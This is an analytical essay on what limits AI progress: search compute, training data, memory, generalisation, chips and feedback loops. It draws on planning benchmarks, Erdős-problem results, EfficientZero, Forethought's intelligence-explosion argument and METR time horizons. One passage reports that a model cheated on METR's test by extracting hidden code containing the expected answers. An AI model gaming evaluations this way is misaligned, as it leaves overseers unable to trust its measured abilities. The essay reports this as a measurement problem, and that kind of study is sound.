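Several of the plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. If errors compounded in the simple way LeCun assumes, a plan of that length would need a per-step error rate well below one in a thousand.

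The models seem to have succeeded partly by using methods that need little search. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the stacks. This makes the plan longer than necessary but needs hardly any search, and the test accepted any valid plan. The language models did best in domains with repetitive action patterns. In Rovers, a domain about managing resources, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 of 45 tasks, compared with 34 for LAMA. In Sokoban, it solved 15, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu.

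Recognition also explains some of the results with random names. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it regularly identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone. But in the other four, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total with random names than with the original ones, so it wasn't just recalling familiar puzzles.

The random names made Gemini 3.1 Pro reason for longer, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens, but it solved fewer tasks. A higher limit might have recovered some of the loss. Extra attempts could have raised the scores but not lowered them, because the validation program rejects every faulty plan.

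Language models need far more computing resources to plan than classical planners do. The classical planners typically solve a task within seconds on a single core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the jump in performance from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 to training for problems that require reasoning. That training also led the model to reason at greater length, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better knowledge and how much from more test-time compute.

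### Sixty-eight open problems

The Erdős problems test how much additional search helps when nobody knows the answer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (1 September 2026) presents 68 problems, all unsolved in August 2026, that the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose as both difficult and important. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with one attempt per problem and a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

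A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Epoch AI then ran more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
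| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. The problem is to find how small the largest member of a set of positive whole numbers can be, for a set of a given size, if every subset must have a different sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member could be smaller than in the powers of two by at most a fixed factor, however many numbers the set contains. Astra disproved this with a construction that exceeds any fixed factor once the set is large enough.

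In the table, ten of the 14 successful attempts were on two problems, which Astra solved every time. If all the problems had been equally hard, the successes would almost certainly have been spread over many more than five of them. Repeated attempts matter for the three problems that Astra solved only some of the time. With a one-in-three chance per attempt, at least one of five attempts succeeds 87% of the time. On most of the listed problems, Astra made two to five attempts and none succeeded.

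Returns diminished quickly as budgets grew. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. All attempts together cost over $220,000, so eleven times the money bought two and a half times as many solutions. The implied elasticity of about 0.4 is very rough, because the extra attempts were unsystematic and some went to problems Astra had already solved.

A pricing error in the benchmark run gives a second estimate. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered the attempts at an older model's price, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost between $545 and $572. The extra spending produced one more solution, to problem 1, but Epoch AI didn't count it.

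These costs look high next to the companies' own announcements. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI said the tokens needed to find ten new mathematical results in August 2026 would cost roughly $2,000. That is about $200 per result, a fiftieth of the expected cost in the benchmark. But the problems were different, and the benchmark cost includes failures and the labour of writing proofs in Lean. Companies usually announce only their successes. In January 2026, AI attempts on Erdős problems had a success rate of 1% to 2% in a database that also counted failures, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

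### Money, time and better models

All of Astra's failed benchmark attempts ended because they ran out of money, not time. If Astra had produced tokens twice as fast at the same price, its 15-hour disproof of problem 74 would have taken about seven and a half hours, but its score would still have been 2 out of 68. Faster hardware could raise the score only if it also made tokens cheaper, and even a budget nearly twice as large added only one solution.

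A newer model made a bigger difference. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. OpenAI said almost all of its 372 new results came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). If so, the gain didn't come from large teams of agents, but it may well have come with a longer search than Astra's on $300, because one agent can use a great deal of computation.

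More elaborate search procedures have not clearly helped either. Epoch AI's agent could delegate work to copies of itself and consult 476,000 mathematics papers. In an earlier test on other open conjectures, neither feature made it more accurate than a basic agent with few tools. Adamczewski and Bloom kept both features in case future models use them better.

Spending on search therefore helps most on problems where answers can be checked exactly and the model already succeeds occasionally. Jones could trade training for search at a steady rate in Hex, where every position has a winner determined by the rules. A company that wants a good business plan from a language model has no exact check. It can generate a thousand plans overnight, but it has to choose among them with a judge that makes mistakes. By the formula above, generating ten thousand wouldn't make the chosen plan any more reliable.

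## Whether learning data is the tighter limit

Data may be the bottleneck because a system has no sound basis for judging the plans it finds unless it has learned from the right examples, and with enough of them it needs little search. For example, a company with records of thousands of past business plans and their outcomes could train a model to judge plans better, or even one that proposes good plans straight away.

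The case that learning data is the tighter limit rests on *sample efficiency*, which is how much a system learns from a given amount of experience or data. People are far more sample-efficient than AI systems.

### How much more data AI needs than people

Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person who takes in 2,000 words an hour will have encountered about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and 20 trillion is 100,000 times the person's total. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo's and Tesla's cars rely on 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager has taken in, even counting the 16 years of life before that practice.

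One objection is that evolution has already done most of a person's training. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of a leading model fill terabytes, so evolution can't have stored anything like a trained network. It may instead have found a good learning method. Another objection is that people also learn from sight and sound, but people born blind or deaf miss much of that input and are just as intelligent.

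A third objection is that larger models learn more from each token. The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, shows how far that can go. It gives the prediction error of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $E$, $A$ and $B$ are constants, $\alpha$ is 0.34 and $\beta$ is 0.28. If a developer divides computation between size and data in the best way, the size term equals $\beta/\alpha$ = 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the error. The model could then manage with $1.82^{1/0.28}$, or about 8.5, times less data. That is tiny next to a gap of 100,000. The law describes one kind of model, though, and has nothing to say about learning methods nobody has found yet.

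Patel also explains why this inefficiency often doesn't matter. Nobody would train a human programmer who had to read all the public code on GitHub first, but an AI developer can spread the cost of training a model over billions of sessions. Poor sample efficiency matters most for tasks with few examples and for jobs where new problems keep coming up.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A shortage of *quantity* means too few examples of the kind a developer already has, such as coding problems of the same difficulty. A shortage of *quality* means the examples show the right skills performed at too low a standard. A shortage of *coverage* means the data leaves out a skill, such as how to run a particular factory machine.

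Even the quantity of available text may be running short. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by humans, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest training sets are now approaching that size. Forethought thinks that limits on the quantity and quality of text are already reducing the gains from training on more of it, but that reinforcement learning kept overall progress going in 2025.

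Reinforcement learning needs *environments*, which are tasks a model can attempt on a computer, each with a way to score the result. Spending is the best available guide to demand. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, and some guesses put data generation at about 20% of their computation. Forethought cites reports that Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data, had annualised revenue of roughly $2 billion by mid-2026, and that its competitor Surge AI had about $1 billion. These figures include commissions and routine work, so they overstate how much expert work goes into the leading models.

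The supply of training environments depends on the people who build them. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites the start-up Mechanize, where one engineer spends about a week building an environment around a single failure of a leading model. At that rate, 10,000 environments would take about 200 years of engineers' time. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for testing how models resist malicious instructions, told the news site Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire".

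Training in these environments is a kind of search. According to Patel, a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, and training then makes the successful attempts more likely. Faster search would produce more attempts per hour, but it wouldn't create new tasks. It also wouldn't help with tasks the model never solves, which is one reason companies pay experts for worked examples.

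### Searching old experience again

Planning can substitute for data in two ways. One is self-play, in which a program that knows the rules of a game produces its own training games. The other is *reanalysis*, which helps when experience is hard to collect. The program returns to situations it recorded earlier, searches them again with its current network, and trains on the new results. As the network improves, the same recording yields better training targets, though the repeated searches take more computation.

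Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, built EfficientZero on the version of MuZero that uses reanalysis. They gave it 100,000 steps in each of 26 Atari games, about two hours of play per game, and made three changes:

- **Consistency.** MuZero learns its world model only from rewards, values and moves, which say little about each frame. EfficientZero also learns to make its predicted next state match the state it computes from the next real frame. That gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step.
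- **Total reward.** In Pong, it is easy to see that a motionless paddle will miss the ball but hard to predict in which frame the point will be lost. EfficientZero therefore predicts the total reward over a stretch of imagined steps instead of the reward at each step.
- **Correcting old recordings.** An old recording shows what a weaker player earned. EfficientZero uses fewer of the recorded rewards the older the recording is, and estimates the rest with a new search.

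With $l$ recorded rewards $u$, the corrected target for the value at step $t$ is

$$z_t = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\gamma^i u_{t+i} + \gamma^l\, v^{\text{search}}_{t+l}$$

Suppose the old player scored 1 point, then missed the ball and earned nothing for four more steps, and the network values the final position at 2. Without discounting, the usual five-step target is 1 + 2 = 3. The current player would have hit the ball. If EfficientZero keeps only the first reward and a new search values the position right after it at 5, the target becomes 1 + 5 = 6.

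Ye and colleagues scored each game on a scale where random play gets 0% and a person with about two hours of practice gets 100%. They then removed one change at a time.

| Version | Mean score | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full EfficientZero | 194% | 109% |
| Without correction of old recordings | 147% | 84% |
| Without total-reward prediction | 148% | 55% |
| Without consistency | 88% | 34% |
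| MuZero with the same amount of play | 56% | 23% |

DQN, DeepMind's early Atari program, had a mean of 220% and a median of 96%, but with 500 times as much play.

The consistency change made the most difference, and it improves the world model without adding any search. But SPR, an earlier system that trained its predictions in a similar way but didn't search, reached a mean of only 70%. EfficientZero reached 88% without the consistency change and 194% with it. The systems differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that search and a good model each make the other more valuable. Ye and colleagues didn't report how the scores change with the amount of search, so the experiment doesn't show what faster planning would have added.

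### The dispute over human-level learning

EfficientZero was the first system to beat the average human score with two hours of play per game, but its average of 194% of the human score is misleading. Breakout and Demon Attack alone contribute 82 of those percentage points, based on the game scores that Ye and colleagues report. EfficientZero outscored people in 14 of the 26 games. In Private Eye, it scored 97 points, while the human score was 69,571.

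In November 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether the result was a sudden leap of the kind Christiano considered unlikely in important areas of AI. Yudkowsky thought it might be. He wanted to know how much more play the previous best method would have needed to do as well, and passed on an estimate of about four times as much for MuZero with reanalysis. Christiano suspected the true figure was higher. But he guessed that the previous two years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain didn't surprise him, especially in an area where few people were working.

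Christiano also called the task "totally unrelated to the way in which humans learn such games quickly". EfficientZero uses most of its two hours to learn to see, while a person starts the game already knowing what a ball is. One could equally say this makes the result more impressive, because EfficientZero started from nothing. Either way, the comparison doesn't show whether a system with years of experience could pick up a new skill as quickly as an adult.

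### What later systems achieved

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to robot-like control and raised the Atari scores further. All the systems below had about two hours of play per game.

| System | Planning | Mean score | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPR | None | 70% | 42% |
| DreamerV3 | In training only | 112% | 49% |
| EfficientZero | Tree search | 194% | 109% |
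| BBF | None | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 | Tree search | 243% | 129% |

BBF came close to EfficientZero V2 without any search. It used a larger network and trained on each piece of experience more often. So planning is only one way to use extra computation in place of data.

EfficientZero V2 relies more on search than its predecessor. For old recordings, it ignores the recorded rewards and uses the average value from a new search as the training target. It still uses the recorded rewards early in training and for fresh recordings, because errors in the learned model would otherwise make the targets inaccurate. So the program needs some real data before search can replace more of it.

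More search helped on harder control tasks. When a simulated four-legged robot was learning to walk, results improved as Wang and colleagues raised the number of search simulations from 8 to 16 and then to 32. But planners differed far more in how many states they predicted than in how well they scored. Over 20 control tasks, TD-MPC2 averaged 741 points while predicting 9,216 states per decision, and EfficientZero V2 averaged 723 while predicting 32. EfficientZero V2's lead over other methods shrank when all of them had more data.

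### Where planning cannot replace data

Search works out the consequences of what a model already contains, so it can't supply a fact that the model lacks. A commuter can compare routes all evening, but if a tram line opened this morning and nobody has timed it, she will have to ride it or ask someone who has to find out how long it takes.

To produce trustworthy training data, a search needs a way to predict what an action would lead to and a way to judge whether the result was good. The rules of Go provide both, and Lean provides an exact verifier for mathematics. Many jobs have neither, and an inaccurate verifier quickly spoils the data. With the least accurate one in the earlier example, about two thirds of the answers accepted for training would be wrong.

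| Shortage | Example | What planning can add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity | Too few games of Go | As many as the computer has time to play |
| Quality | Proofs that are weaker than an expert's | Better ones, if a program can check them |
| Coverage | No record of how to run a factory machine | Little, until someone supplies records or a simulator |

Reed thinks that coverage is the real obstacle and that better sample efficiency can't remove it, because learning ten times as much from each example doesn't help a system that has no relevant examples. For most tasks, he argues, the internet has descriptions and advice but no step-by-step record of anyone doing the task. Training on descriptions and advice is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the code is the finished work.

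Simulation doesn't solve this problem either, in Reed's view. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. A system that used such a grader to improve itself could raise its score without getting better. He adds that some data, such as which products customers will buy, can't be calculated because it doesn't exist until people act.

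Reed admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess, and it may be too strong. V-JEPA 2 needed only a little robot video because it had already learned a lot from ordinary internet video. One kind of data can therefore partly replace another, although the model still needed some recordings of a real robot.

### Learning from an agent's own experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who developed Dyna, are more hopeful in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that human data is nearing its limit in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people know. They say agents should instead learn mainly from what happens when they act, over months or years. Rewards should come from measurable results, such as a user's heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, rather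 than from a person's opinion of an answer.

This proposal includes planning with a world model. The essay's main example is AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more.

AlphaProof could do this because Lean checks a proof in moments and a failed attempt does no harm. A health assistant has to wait a month to get a month of results. Faster planning would help it learn more from that month by reanalysing it many times, but it couldn't find out how a treatment works without someone trying it. Transformer, citing a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reports that AlphaZero mastered chess in hours, whereas self-driving cars have taken decades, partly because developers can't let them learn by crashing.

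### Forethought's four bottlenecks

In an essay, the research organisation Forethought asks whether a lack of data could prevent a *software intelligence explosion*. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and make their successors better at it, so progress keeps accelerating even though computing power hardly grows. Forethought considers four possible bottlenecks and concludes that they would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

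Today's methods might need millions of recorded examples of people at work in each occupation, which would take years to collect. Forethought replies that AI researchers would first invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. For each job, 1,000 people could then record their work for four months, which would give the system over 300 years of experience.

The second argument is that past progress depended on training sets growing exponentially, and that this growth can't continue. The reply is that software progress means getting the same ability from less computation and less data. Researchers can also run many experiments on the same dataset.

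The third is the human quality ceiling. So far, companies have improved their data by collecting what experts know, but that source runs out once systems are better than the experts. Forethought expects AI to make better examples itself by thinking for longer, and to set itself tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find. This is essentially AlphaZero's training loop, so planning speed becomes more valuable as people have less to teach these systems.

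The fourth is that little has been written about a new method when it first appears. Current models were trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs about transformers. If an AI system invented a replacement, its successors would have only a few reports to learn from and might do worse research with the new method than with the old one. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". It replies that AI could write a large and varied set of examples, or learn more from each one, although both would take time.

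Forethought adds that the last two bottlenecks slow progress by about the same proportion at every stage. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a lack of data makes each step take 50% longer, the steps take six months and one and a half months, so progress is slower but still accelerates.

This depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. If each step would otherwise take a fraction $q$ of the time of the one before, and the handicap grows by a factor $g$ per step, the steps keep getting shorter only if

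$$q\,g < 1$$

In Forethought's example, $q$ is ¼, so the handicap would have to grow fourfold per step to stop the acceleration. If each step instead took 80% as long as the last, a handicap that grew by 25% per step would be enough to stop it. Forethought gives reasons to expect a one-time slowdown, but it has no measurements of $g$.

Forethought's argument also starts from the point where AI systems do research about as well as a company's human researchers. Forethought accepts that data could significantly delay reaching that point, because there is plenty of code to learn from but few examples of good research judgement. So on its account, data may well be the bottleneck now.

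### Will AI find a better way to learn first?

In its first reply, Forethought assumes that AI will discover a sample-efficient learning algorithm before it has data on most jobs. People can learn from little data, which shows that such an algorithm is possible. Forethought sees four routes to it: better training methods, learning from material in the model's context while it works, synthetic data, and a large search for entirely new approaches.

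It also argues that learning algorithms carry over to new tasks much better than trained networks do, and gives AlphaZero's method as an example. The two versions of EfficientZero provide some support, since the same basic method worked in Atari games and control tasks. But Wang and colleagues had to redesign the search before it could handle continuous movements, so a method may transfer only after further research, which automated researchers might do quickly.

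The record of language models is less encouraging. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data, not better algorithms, may explain most software progress. Patel offers as indirect evidence that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He thinks they can catch up because anyone can collect a closed model's answers and train on them, whereas training tricks stay secret. But ideas also spread through papers and staff who change jobs, so the short lag doesn't prove that data explains most of the progress. Forethought itself says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved.

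A reader of Forethought's essay objected that good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field, which may require learning from few examples, as people do. If so, AI would need human-like sample efficiency before it could take over the research meant to produce that efficiency. The essay answers a similar objection by arguing that AI could make up for the weakness with many copies, constant checking and long reasoning, while people continued to do the parts of the research where data is scarce. If the checks were reliable, this approach would make planning speed more important.

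Reed objects that researchers can't tell which learning algorithm is best without testing the candidates on a varied set of real problems. Forethought thinks digital tasks are varied enough. If an algorithm developed on mathematics and programming also learned video games and accounting software quickly, that would be good evidence that it could learn other jobs. Companies could run this test now, and a failure would count heavily against Forethought's view.

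Even a very efficient learner would need access to real records, and their owners might refuse to share them. Forethought illustrates this with three firms that each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9, but if only two sell, it earns $5 and the firm that held out takes $4. When all three sell, at least one gets no more than $3, so that firm would earn more by holding out. Forethought still expects most work in competitive industries to be automated within a year of the explosion, because a firm that held out would struggle against rivals that used AI.

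The two sides disagree mainly about timing. According to Transformer, optimists expect AI to transform the world within months of taking over its own research, while sceptics expect it to take five years, 20 years or longer. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill) argues that the data and assumptions behind the debate are weaker than most people realise. One useful experiment would be to train models with old and new algorithms on exactly the same data. If the models with new algorithms learned hardly any more, Forethought's first reply would depend on a breakthrough with little precedent in language models.

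## Memory, generalisation, computing power and feedback as limits

A system that learned from as few examples as a person does would still do most jobs poorly if it forgot everything overnight. Language models nearly have this problem, because developers normally fix a model's weights before release. Anything the model works out during use lasts only as long as it stays in the *context*, the text the model is currently processing. *Continual learning* would mean retaining such lessons permanently.

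OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy said in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that general AI was about a decade away, partly because models lack continual learning. He compared a model's context to a person's waking day. A model starts each session from scratch, he said, whereas people seem to turn some of the day into lasting knowledge while they sleep. AlphaZero did something like this during training, when it stored the results of its searches in its network.

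Forgetting slows planning down because the system has to repeat work. Suppose an agent makes 100 moves in a game and each move takes one minute of new reasoning. If it keeps its earlier reasoning, it needs 100 minutes. If it has to redo all its earlier reasoning before each move, it needs 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 minutes, so it would have to think roughly 50 times as fast to finish in the same time. Most real systems fall in between, because they can keep notes.

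### Two scores for the same model

ARC-AGI-3 provides the best current evidence of how much memory helps. It is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player must discover the rules and the goal before planning how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for Astra with two *harnesses*, programs that connect a model to the games. With the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

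The two scores people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. The full results allow a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from none to the maximum added 27.5 points. Switching to OpenAI's context management added 61.5 points with no reasoning effort. So memory was the bottleneck for this model on these games, and extra thinking only partly made up for the lack of it. In the cases Astra solved with both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens with OpenAI's context management and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

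The comparison keeps the model and the games the same, but it doesn't fully isolate memory. It changes two features at once, and OpenAI designed both for its own models, so Astra may be better adapted to working that way. The preserved reasoning may also contain unfinished plans, so part of the gain may come from not having to plan again. The memory only has to last for one game, so these games don't test what an assistant needs in order to learn a company's habits over six months.

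The same features had already helped an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. But memory can't explain all of Astra's lead. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Tripling GPT-5.6 Sol's score would bring it to only about 23%, so if the gain carries over to the same games, Astra with poor memory still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol would with good memory.

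Planning seems to have been easier for Astra than finding out a game's rules. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, the model wrote its own search programs. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the board. Once the rules are known, an ordinary computer can search a small maze almost instantly.

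Astra achieved these results with notes and a well-managed context, so people who think memory needs no separate solution can cite them as evidence. Those methods may be enough for facts and plans, but less clearly for skills that take long practice, because reading an expert's notes doesn't give a beginner the expert's skill.

### Generalisation and reliability

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the more basic problem is that models generalise far worse than people. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he described a model that fixes a bug and introduces a second one, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. He suspected that companies design their training tasks with the public tests in mind, so models do better on the tests than in ordinary use. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming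 for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a classmate who practises for 100 hours and has more general talent.

Karpathy gave a similar example, in which coding models kept steering an unusual program he was writing back toward the standard way of doing things. In planning terms, such a model has learned which moves are normally good and relies on them even in new situations where they are wrong. Hamrick and colleagues found that more search did little to help MuZero in unfamiliar mazes, which suggests that faster planning wouldn't fix this problem by itself.

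Reliability is a related limit. Karpathy, who worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, said each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. Long jobs need several nines because errors compound, so a demonstration can look impressive years before the product is dependable.

### How long a task can AI complete?

The non-profit METR measures this with *time horizons*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates the horizon from a curve fitted to the model's successes and failures.

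The horizon is much shorter when people need the model to be reliable. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but 27 minutes at 80%. If its chance of failing were the same in every minute of a task, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes. The model therefore fails at some short tasks for reasons that have little to do with their length.

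METR's results for GPT-5 support this. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts with an exact checker would help with the mixed third, raising success to about two thirds. To do the tasks it always failed, the model probably needs knowledge or skills that more attempts of the same kind won't supply.

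A long time horizon also doesn't mean the model searched through a long plan. METR doesn't count imagined steps or even the time the AI spends. The agents it tests usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do, partly because they take fewer actions and often write a program in one go. A model's horizon can grow because the model searches more, remembers more or recognises the solution.

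A very large search is not necessarily a long task. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. In a long task, each step depends on earlier steps, as in debugging a system where every repair exposes another fault.

### Why the 2026 figures are hard to read

METR's test has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026), and The Decoder reports that just five take 16 hours or more. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, a range in which it considers its measurements unreliable.

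Cheating makes the figures even less certain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. A search with a weak verifier carries the same risk. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

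The time-horizon scale also has problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, the doubling time hardly changed, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

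Real work is harder still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that Google and OpenAI published about their own staff's use of AI in November 2026 or shortly before. After he adjusts for unclear instructions and faulty tools, the models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He estimates that METR-style forecasts are 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI. Part of this gap comes from how task length is defined, because METR's times are for skilled people new to the project, and someone who knows it may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three to four times.

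METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. In one task, models designed tests of AI systems for METR to use, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results roughly fit Sutskever's account, since training by reward works best where a program can check the answer.

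### Experiments, chips and waiting

Fast thinking speeds up only part of a project. An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method must write the code, train a model, wait for the result and often repeat the test at a larger scale. All of this takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of released models.

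Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 30 spent planning and 70 spent waiting for experiments. By Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast planning would only shorten it to 70 days, making it 1.43 times as fast.

| Change | Days needed | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 1 |
| Thinking twice as fast | 85 | 1.18 |
| Thinking ten times as fast | 73 | 1.37 |
| Thinking in no time | 70 | 1.43 |
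| Half the waiting, same thinking speed | 65 | 1.54 |
| Half the waiting, thinking in no time | 35 | 2.86 |

The best reply to this argument, shown in the fifth row, is that a researcher who plans better can skip experiments that would have failed. In this example, avoiding 43% of the waiting saves as much time as infinitely fast thinking. Faster planning could help if the researcher used the extra speed to compare more designs before testing one, so the limit of 1.43 holds only when the list of experiments is fixed. But choosing good experiments also requires predicting their results accurately, and part of the knowledge needed for that comes from earlier experiments.

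Chips can limit progress in another way. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms have so far helped mostly in large training runs. As an extreme case, they suppose that a model's ability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the computing power used in training. If both are 10, ability is 100. Making the algorithms ten times better leaves it at 100, because the computing power to use them is missing. Ten times more computing power raises ability to 1,000, and increasing both raises it to 10,000. In such a world, a brilliant automated researcher would soon be waiting for chips. The evidence may also have a milder explanation. Researchers expected computing power to keep growing, so they had little reason to look for methods that work without it.

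Getting more chips depends on electricity, money and politics. Opposition from local residents led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Waiting also limits how explosive a feedback loop can become. Suppose the first generation of an AI system takes six months to build the second, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. Any number of generations could then be built within 12 months. But if training and testing always take at least one month, there can be at most 12 generations a year. Progress could still be very fast, but it couldn't become infinite in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes the general point that infinite growth in a finite time requires the duration of each cycle to shrink rapidly toward zero.

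Outside AI research, the wait for feedback is often longer and harder to avoid. The health assistant needs a month to collect a month of results, and a chemist can't make a crystal grow faster by thinking faster.

### Do the feedback loops sustain themselves?

AI could ease several of these limits at once by improving its own successors. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this process would keep accelerating without more human staff or computing power. Their estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score.

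The calculation uses rough historical figures, in which research effort at the leading companies and the efficiency of algorithms have each tripled every year. A tripling of efficiency is worth about seven ECI points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort again, or raise research productivity by about 15% per point.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI tools gave engineers no clear benefit. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic said AI made them four times as productive. That gain works out to about 9% per point over the 16 points. Seven points would then multiply research effort by about 1.9 instead of 3, so the loop would weaken without outside help. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, but they also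 think the return per point is rising.

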